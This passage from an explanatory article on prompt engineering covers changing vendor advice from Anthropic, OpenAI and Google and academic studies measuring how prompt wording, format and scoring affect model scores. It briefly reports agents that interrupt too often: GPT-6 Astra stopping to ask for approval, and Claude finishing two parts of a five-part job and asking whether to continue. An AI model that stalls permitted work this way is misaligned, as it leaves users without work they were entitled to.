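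Anthropic's staff have described the result with varying enthusiasm. In his post, Shihipar claims only that the tests detected no loss, but in the interview he called removing examples "extremely helpful". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, went further, saying in an interview that the model seemed smarter without the prompt in some tests, as reported in Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published scores for any of these claims.

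Even "no measurable loss" depends on the size of the test. If each version of a prompt solves a proportion $p$ of $n$ tasks, and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two versions each solved about 70% of a separate set of 500 tasks (invented numbers), the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 2.9 percentage points, so a real loss of three points would usually go undetected. Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used or how it compared the versions.

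When Willison asked Wu whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt was an improvement, she said they didn't have complete confidence. They run a set of external tests and a larger internal set, mostly on whether Claude completes well-defined coding tasks. They are also building tests for habits that annoy users, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. This is much more evidence than most people who write prompts have, but it covers only one product and outsiders can't check it.

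### Advice that expires

Anthropic's November 2025 post recommended prefilling, in which the developer writes the first characters of the model's answer. For instance, starting the answer with an opening brace makes the model more likely to produce structured data without an introduction. However, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that end with a prefilled answer. Anthropic now recommends using a feature that forces the output into a set format, or telling the model to skip the introduction.

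Other tips work on most models but cause problems on one. Anthropic says that asking Claude to check its answer before finishing "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and maths. But it advises developers to delete such requests for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and can waste time and tokens checking it again. A sample instruction to write in paragraphs rather than lists can remove structure that the content needs on Fable 5.1, which uses less formatting by default.

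OpenAI's advice on how freely a model should act changed direction between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent, and suggested a short policy requiring confirmation before purchases, destructive actions or a material expansion of the task. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask, so OpenAI's sample prompts tell it to favour action, treat "can you..." as a request to do the work, and prepare everything it can before asking for approval. A developer who carried over a cautious policy from GPT-5.6 could end up with an agent that keeps interrupting.

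After two guides in favour of short prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 page offers eleven sample prompts to add. One bans a list of stock phrases that includes "delve" and "leverage". Another tells the model not to write tests for small changes that are easy to reverse. OpenAI also strongly recommends auditing old instruction files, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to their contents. The faults the sample prompts target are probably real, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. But OpenAI gives no test results to show how well the prompts correct them, and it tells developers to test them.

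Google's advice on temperature has changed too. Its whitepaper recommended zero for questions with a single correct answer. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving the setting at 1.0 and warns that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance.

Anthropic warned that moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 might require changes to prompts, but it expects prompts for Fable 5 to work unchanged on Fable 5.1. It still tells developers to retest the effort setting, because the amount of thinking that "medium" produces differs between models. OpenAI's general guide recommends fixing an application to a dated version of a model and building a set of tests to run before any upgrade. Anthropic tells readers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model only, but it describes the measurement for few of its tips.

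### Where current guides disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about examples, and Anthropic's own advice conflicts. *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer format, tone and structure. Shihipar's post lists giving examples among the practices that had become "myths", saying that examples confine the newest models to a narrow range of solutions. Willison was surprised, since adding examples was one of the main tips he gave people.

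The two positions are mostly compatible. Shihipar was writing about a system prompt that serves a huge variety of coding requests, and especially about examples of how to use tools. He suggests replacing those examples with clearer tool design. A list of permitted statuses such as "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" already gives Claude a hint about how to use a to-do list. Sorting customer messages is a narrower problem, and an example is still an easy way to show how the company files mixed complaints. But Anthropic hasn't published a test that separates these cases, so the boundary between them is a guess.

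Anthropic is also inconsistent about tags and roles. In November 2025 it called both less necessary with modern models. It said clear headings and white space usually work as well as XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where each piece of text begins and ends. It also warned against inflated roles such as "a world-renowned expert". Its current documentation recommends tags and roles without that reservation. OpenAI's general guide includes a sample prompt that begins "You are a world class web developer" and then lists four steps. This prompt conflicts with Anthropic's warning about roles and with OpenAI's own advice for GPT-5.5, the guide's suggested default model.

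The companies also differ on where to put documents. Anthropic says that placing long documents near the top, above the instructions and examples, improves performance on all its models. OpenAI usually puts extra context near the end of the developer's message, after the instructions and examples, because the context often changes between requests and a prompt that always begins with the same text is cheaper to process. The user's question normally comes after the developer's message, so it follows the documents in either case. The companies therefore differ only on whether the instructions should come before or after the documents, and neither publishes a comparison.

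### Boris Cherny's case against prompt engineering

In July 2026, Diana Hu of the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Cherny, who created Claude Code, whether people still needed to do a lot of prompt engineering. He answered that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" and more about giving Claude a task that seems slightly too hard and a way to verify its work. Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* quotes him as saying verification is probably the most important thing people get wrong.

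Cherny's main example was a rewrite of Claude's desktop app in Swift, Apple's programming language. He gave Claude a virtual Mac and told it to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel and not stop until it was done. By his account, Claude kept working without elaborate instructions and posted screenshots of its progress every few minutes. The job had been running for more than two weeks at the time of the interview, according to Huxiu. Cherny thinks experienced engineers are especially likely to over-specify because older software required detailed instructions. He advises developers to delete their custom instructions every six months and restore a constraint only where the model fails repeatedly.

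Models also write many of the prompts now. Cherny said in June that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting" (Fortune, 2026). This means less work for people, but prompts still matter. Shihipar told Willison that when Claude directs a group of other agents, each one gets a very detailed prompt. In February, Cherny had said Anthropic was still hiring developers because "someone has to prompt the Claudes" (Willison, 2026).

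Some people at Anthropic support the opposing view. The November 2025 post calls prompt engineering a fundamental building block of context engineering, and Shihipar says that people building their own agents should spend a lot of time on the system prompt. Claude Code's system prompt has a designated owner who must approve every change. In *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic describes working with the model as discovering what the user failed to specify, which suggests that the prompt's contents still matter.

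Cherny is closer to this view than the headline suggests. When a model struggles, the fixes he recommends include "better prompting", more context and a new skill. His Swift prompt was short, but it contained the goal, a way of checking and a stopping condition. He rejects the search for "one weird trick" and the habit of dictating every step.

He is experienced, but his evidence consists of individual successes, without a comparison prompt or a count of failures. Anthropic also benefits if customers believe that Claude Code needs no special skill. His argument is strongest for tasks like the Swift rewrite, where Claude can check its work against the old app. Someone screening forum posts for signs of suicidal thinking has no correct answer to check a new post against, so they have to put much more of the judgement into the prompt.

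## Experiments that change the form of a prompt and keep its meaning

The companies' guides seldom compare two wordings of the same request, but academic researchers have published such comparisons since 2021. They change the order of the examples, the punctuation or the phrasing, keep the correct answers the same and measure how much the scores change. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to early 2025 and used models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023. The effect sizes therefore describe older models, although researchers still use the same designs on newer ones.

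### Measuring sensitivity on a small table

Suppose a researcher asks Model X five questions, each in four equivalent wordings, and marks each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Model Y answers the same questions, but the table shows only its totals. All the figures are invented.

| Wording | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Model X's score | Model Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
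| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 80% |

Spread is the gap between the best and worst scores, so it depends on only two of the wordings. For Model X it is 60 points. The standard deviation over prompts uses the scores from all the wordings and measures how far they typically lie from their mean. Model X's mean is 50%, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(30^2+10^2+10^2+30^2)/4}$, or about 22 points.

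The worst-case score can be either the lowest total for any one wording, which is 20% here (wording D), or the average of each question's worst result across the wordings. Model X answers no question correctly in all four wordings, so its worst-case score by the second method is 0%. It answers every question correctly in at least one wording, so its best-case score, the average of each question's best result, is 100%.

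Spearman rank correlation shows whether two models do well with the same wordings. If $d$ is the difference between a wording's ranks for the two models and $n$ is the number of wordings, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Wordings A to D rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for Model X and 3, 1, 4, 2 for Model Y. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 10, so $\rho$ is 0, and knowing the best wording for Model X wouldn't help anyone choose one for Model Y.

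### The order of the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, asked it to classify new ones as positive or negative, and took the more probable label as its answer. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing only the order of the four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

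Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels most common in the prompt, and especially those near the end. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in its training text. On a test with equal numbers of 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". *Order Matters* (2025), a later study that compares the choice of examples with their order, wrongly reports that Zhao and colleagues found GPT-3 relied too much on the early examples.

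Zhao and colleagues corrected for these biases by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each label 50%, but in one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability $p_i$ by its probability for the meaningless input, $p_i^{\text{cf}}$, and picks the label with the largest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{cf}}}$$

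If a real review gets 55% for "Positive", the ratios are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With four examples, calibration raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, already scored 93.6% on the reviews and gained less than a point, but its accuracy on news topics rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Much of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from a misplaced cut-off between labels.

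The order of examples still mattered after calibration. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes, and found that calibration raised the scores, which still varied widely with order. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down, and the rank correlation between the orders' scores on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

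### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the way the prompt numbered its options. In one task, the model had to say whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. These two formats for it differ only in their colons:

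```
Format 1                 Format 2

passage:{text}           passage {text}
 answer:{label}           answer {label}
```

Format 1 scored 4.3% and Format 2 scored 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels would score 25%, so with Format 1 the model must have systematically favoured wrong labels. These scores treat the label with the highest probability as the model's answer. When the researchers instead checked the start of the text the model wrote, Format 1 did better, 61.2% to 33.2%. This reversal is a good reason to ask, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) does, how much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring.

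The main experiment tested models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each task. The median spread across formats was 7.5 points, and the maximum was the often-quoted 76 points, from LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

Formats also affected comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in a different format. Few formats seem to be good regardless of the model. If one format did worse than another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did worse on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

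Testing every format on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to estimate the highest and lowest accuracy across formats. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a random value from each, and tests the format with the highest draw on 20 more questions. It then updates that format's distribution with the results and repeats the process. It uses half its tests to find the best format this way and half to find the worst. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

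### Paraphrased instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote over 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks, and annotators removed the 10–16% that were faulty. The researchers added 14 tasks with paraphrases written by people, and collected about 6.5 million answers across the 39 tasks. They tested 16 open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and ran a smaller experiment on four OpenAI models. For most tasks, an answer had to match the expected text exactly to count as correct.

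Changing a single word produced some of the largest effects. When "Write a word that excludes the letter" became "Write a word that lacks the letter", Flan-T5-XL's score rose from 19% to 81%, but the smaller Flan-T5-Large's fell from 54% to 12%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the prompt put the words in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so the marking script probably failed to recognise many of the answers to the unquoted prompt. Other edits changed the meaning slightly. Asking for a "term", which can contain several words, instead of a "word" lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 81% to 42%.

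The paraphrases also changed which model came first. Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language puzzles and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. In one extreme case, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Each score came from only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 5 points near 50%, so models of similar ability would sometimes swap places by chance.

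Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different users. A company describing a new model should report its average score over many paraphrases. A developer who will choose one template and keep it cares more about the maximum score, but should confirm it on new questions. These scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average.

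### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, 2024) reworded whole requests, because chatbot users don't write templates. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. Seven models answered the original requests and the paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with its own, so a score of 50% means the two were rated equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2%, but its score was 9.38% in the worst case and 54.86% in the best.

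Cao and colleagues calculated the 45.48-point gap by taking the worst and best wording for each request separately and then averaging, the same method that gave 0% and 100% for Model X. No single style of writing lowered the model to 9.38%. The method also counts any randomness in the answers or the judging as an effect of wording, because it picks the highest and lowest of eleven scores. If wording had no effect and each answer won 29% of the time at random, the best-case score would be 98% and the worst-case score almost zero.

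The worst wording was hard to predict. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests. Average scores rose from 19.5% for the smallest Llama to 29.2% for the largest, but the standard deviation also rose, from 13.3 to 15.6 points. This is weak evidence that increasing a model's size doesn't reduce its sensitivity to wording, since the scores of a model that loses almost every comparison have little room to vary.

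All of these studies depend on the paraphrases being equivalent. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, used two models to write nine variations of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One original question was about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and its variation was about the "geographical location" where they meet. The answer "Sudan's confluence" was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum, though it is a reasonable answer to the reworded question.

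### Sensitivity question by question

If two wordings each score 60% but get different questions right, the spread is zero even though many answers have changed. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore compare wordings within each question. If $Y_q(p)$ is the score for question $q$ with wording $p$, their PromptSensiScore averages the difference over all pairs from a set $P$ of wordings, and then over all $N$ questions:

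$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y_q(p_i)-Y_q(p_j)|}{\binom{|P|}{2}}$$

For right-or-wrong answers, this is the chance that the model gets a question right with one of two randomly chosen wordings and wrong with the other. Model X gets Q1 right with two wordings and wrong with two, so its results differ in four of the six pairs. Model X's average over the five questions is 0.6. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a value below 0.1 as robust.

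Zhuo and colleagues tried 12 prompts on eight open models and four tests, covering common sense, science, maths and programming. Some prompts added a role or an emotional appeal, so they differed in more than wording. Adding a single worked example noticeably reduced sensitivity to the prompt. This is compatible with the 2021 results from Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-3 sometimes did worse with one example than with none, because Zhao and colleagues varied the examples, whereas Zhuo and colleagues kept them fixed and varied the rest of the prompt. An example can make the exact wording of an instruction less important and still introduce a bias.

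POSIX, an index by Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), doesn't require correct answers. It takes the model's answer $y_j$ to each wording $x_j$ and measures how much the probability of that answer changes under every other wording $x_i$. With $N$ wordings and $L_j$ tokens in answer $y_j$, the index is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)}\right|$$

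POSIX can detect a shift that is too small to change the answer, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Errica and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures for classification. Sensitivity is the entropy of the labels a model gives one input across rewordings of the prompt, so it is zero if the label never changes. Consistency compares two inputs that belong in the same class and is high if their labels vary in the same way. Suppose a model labels each of two billing complaints Billing under half the wordings and Technical under the other half. Sensitivity is high but consistency is perfect, which suggests that the prompt doesn't distinguish the two categories clearly. If the label varied for only one complaint, the developer would do better to examine that complaint.

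The effect of a prompt's wording depends heavily on the question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single template was rarely best or worst on every example. In tests of four models, the interaction between template and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples.

### Many features at once

Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. For example, a colon might help with numbered options and hurt with lettered ones. Voronov and colleagues (2024) varied how worked examples separate the input from the answer. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, Voronov's team also tested how this interacts with the phrasing of the instruction, the number of examples and the size of the model. DOVE, a dataset that Habba and colleagues released in 2025, varies separators, option labels, instruction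 wording and examples together. It contains more than 250 million model outputs, with thousands of variations for a single question, so researchers can distinguish questions that a model fails in every form from those it fails only in some.

Few teams can afford that. PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), estimates the scores of many templates from a small sample of answers. Picture a large version of the invented table, with a row for each template and a column for each question, and most of the cells empty. PromptEval fits a model borrowed from educational testing, whose simplest form is

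$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the quality of template $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$. A right answer to a hard question raises a template's estimated quality more than a right answer to an easy one. The fitted model fills the empty cells with probabilities, and the average of each row is that template's estimated score. A researcher can then find the median score or the worst 5%. Polo and colleagues estimated this distribution for 100 templates on MMLU by evaluating 2% of the cells, as many as running two templates in full.

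The simple form assumes that a better template is better on every question, which Sadrieh's results contradict. The estimated averages can still be accurate if errors on individual questions mostly cancel out, but the method is less suited to predicting whether a model will fail on a particular question.

### The largest gap and the typical one

A large gap between two formats' scores, if it exceeds sampling noise, shows that the form of a prompt can affect scores. It is poor evidence of how much format matters in ordinary use, because the spread between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of formats tried. In Sclar and colleagues' study, scores on the median task had a standard deviation of about 4 points across 500 formats on LLaMA-2-7B. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two random formats would differ by 4.5 points on average, and the expected spread would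 be 12 points among ten formats and 24 among 500. The 4 points include some sampling error, because the study tested each format on only 250 questions.

A single bad template can also produce most of the spread. *SCORE* (2025) tested ten prompts on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama-3.1 70B averaged 65.7%, with scores ranging from 54.8% to 68.3%. The average is so close to the maximum that most of the prompts must have performed similarly. Llama-3.1 405B's scores varied by only 4.4 points.

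Worst cases matter when a failure would be serious, or when so many people use a system that some will choose the bad wording. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across formats when comparing models, but they accept that a developer can reasonably pick one format that works and build on it.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to two commercial models from 2025, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average gap between the best and worst results was 0.4 points with paraphrases and 6.5 points with typos and other damage to words. For GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the gaps were 5.7 and 9.3 points. The study ran each prompt only once, so these figures include sampling noise.

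## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring

A model's score can change with the wording of a prompt even if its answers are just as good, because a scoring method that suits one template may fail on another. Two studies seem to disagree about how much this matters, partly because the first concerns average scores and the second concerns individual questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring and that current models are fairly robust. Romanou and colleagues, who built Brittlebench at Meta, estimate that changes to the prompt account for between a quarter and a half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly.

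### The same models, marked in two ways

Zhao et al. and Sclar et al. used log-likelihood scoring, which takes the most probable of the listed options as the model's answer, regardless of what the model writes. A model judge is a second language model that grades the written answer as correct or incorrect.

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. To score the answers, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and used it to judge whether the two answers matched.

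The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5. The correct figure is probably 1.7.)

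Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 25%, and the templates may explain how a capable model could score so low. One includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows it will start with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token are a poor guide to which option it would choose.

The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates:

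| Benchmark | Four open models, log-likelihood | Same four, model judge | All seven, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if about two-fifths of template pairs differed by one such swap. Such swaps are unsurprising on ARC-Challenge, where two of the open models were less than a point apart. The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA is much less reassuring. Adding the commercial models raises it to 0.90, probably because a few large gaps in ability keep most of the order fixed.

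Rule-based marking can work well if the rules are good. On a competition maths benchmark where the software recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings correlated at 0.96 with either method. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, had a standard deviation of 14.1 points with the older scoring and 1.8 with the judge, so newer models don't explain the stability. Its average also rose from 37% to 56% with the judge. These results cast doubt on some of the largest gaps from that period, including those found with FormatSpread and those Mizrahi and colleagues found with exact matching.

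### What people found when they marked the answers

A lenient judge could make a model look stable by accepting nearly everything. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, 3,600 answers in total. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall Cohen's κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but the students also disagreed with one another more often there.

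For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. But the figure was only 52% on GPQA, so for nearly half of those questions, whether the model was right depended on the template.

### Splitting the variance between questions and wordings

Brittlebench's measure, like PromptSensiScore, compares wordings within each question. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly with wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of wordings with which it gets question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ its overall accuracy on $N$ questions. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 and has mean $\bar p$ has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which splits into two parts:

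$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

We can check this by expanding the square. The item part is the mean of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and the prompt part is $\bar p$ minus the mean of $p_i^2$. When we add them, the means of $p_i^2$ cancel, leaving $\bar p - \bar p^2$.

The item part is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The prompt part is large if the model often gets the same question right with one wording and wrong with another. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the prompt part divided by the total. Here is an invented example with four questions and four wordings:

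| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | $p_i$ | $(p_i-\bar p)^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Q3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The model's success on Q3 and Q4 depends entirely on the wording, so wording accounts for half the variance. But every wording scores 50%, so the spread and the standard deviation over prompts are both zero, and the model would count as perfectly robust by the measures in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

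The students' marks allow a direct comparison between the two studies. Hua and colleagues report the agreement between templates as Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two sets of verdicts. With 12 templates, the prompt part's share of the variance is $\tfrac{11}{12}(1-\kappa)$, which gives:

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict with all 12 templates | Share of variance due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
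| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 19% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 25% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 30% |

These shares are close to Brittlebench's figure of just over 25% for commercial models, even though they come from the paper that plays down prompt sensitivity. The shares are rough because each is based on 50 questions, and they include any sampling noise and marking errors.

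Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both papers can be right. Differences between the templates' average scores account for only about 0.02% of the variance in its answers, but the prompt's total share in the students' sample is 22%. Nearly all the effect is therefore like that in Q3 and Q4, where a template helps on some questions and hurts on others. Sadrieh estimates that the match between template and example accounts for 54% of variability, which is the same pattern.

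A researcher who wants Gemma-2's average score on a large science test could use almost any of the 12 templates, provided the marking is sound. Someone with a single hard question has more reason to try a second wording, although some of the changes in the answer would also occur if they asked again in the same words.

### Brittlebench's edits and their effects

Besides Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, Romanou and colleagues tested six open models. They damaged words, padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows the loss from the worst edit of each type, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

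| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except on GPT-5, and they raised the average scores of two Llama models by 2 to 3 points. This fits the stable averages in *Flaw or Artifact?*. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's paraphrases standardise the language and make the questions easier to read.

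Typos differ from paraphrases because the model first has to work out what the damaged text says. Brittlebench's default setting damages about half the words in a question, far more than most people would mistype. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged only 5 of 2,400 damaged questions as having lost crucial information, so almost all were still answerable. The losses matter to a company whose customers type carelessly or whose software extracts text badly from scanned pages, but they are little help to a developer choosing between two cleanly written instructions.

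Romanou and colleagues attribute about half the variance to the prompt in most of the open models, but acknowledge that harsher edits to the prompt would automatically raise that share. They give no separate share for paraphrases, which would be the best comparison with Hua and colleagues' templates.

Both studies found a high share on GPQA. A likely reason is guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options will keep changing its answer however the prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models now score at similar levels on GPQA and MMLU, so the models differ mainly in robustness. But their formula splits the variance separately for each model before combining the results, so similarity between models can't raise the share.

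In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This finding is also less dramatic than it sounds, because any change counts, including a swap between two models with almost equal scores. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation only to 0.94. The average correlations without worked examples were 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.63 for added blank lines.

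### Unreadable answers

Brittlebench scores its multiple-choice tests by reading only the letter that the model puts inside an answer tag, rather than by log-likelihood. The model may reason freely, but a correct answer outside the tag earns nothing. This makes Brittlebench vulnerable to the fault that Hua and colleagues describe.

The headline drop of about 21% looks like an effect of the scoring. In that result, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding lowered its score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score roughly 20–25%, so a model could get 10.7% only by systematically choosing wrong options or by often failing to put a readable letter in the tag. The second is much more likely. Such failures would still be a problem for an engineer whose software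 depends on the tag, but they wouldn't show that the quotation marks made the model worse at science or logic.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 leaves out the questions where the software could not find an answer. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered the model's score by 2.8 points in this analysis, compared with an average of 5.1 for the same edits in the main results. Leaving out those questions may explain part of the difference. The analysis also pools the remaining questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

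Some drops in score come from worse answers rather than from the scoring. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% when words in the prompt were damaged. Models copied the damage into their code, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. A judge might recognise the intended logic, but the code would not run.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they call their prompt share an upper bound. GPT-5's results are especially hard to generalise. With minimal reasoning, it scored 74.0% on the unedited prompts, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 81.5%. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points when the team resampled the six benchmarks.

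Together, the two studies suggest that faulty marking produced many of the largest swings in average scores. Individual answers still change, partly because of sampling noise. To separate the causes, a researcher could repeat Brittlebench's unedited prompts several times and have a judge with the answer key mark all the written answers.

### The judge has a prompt too

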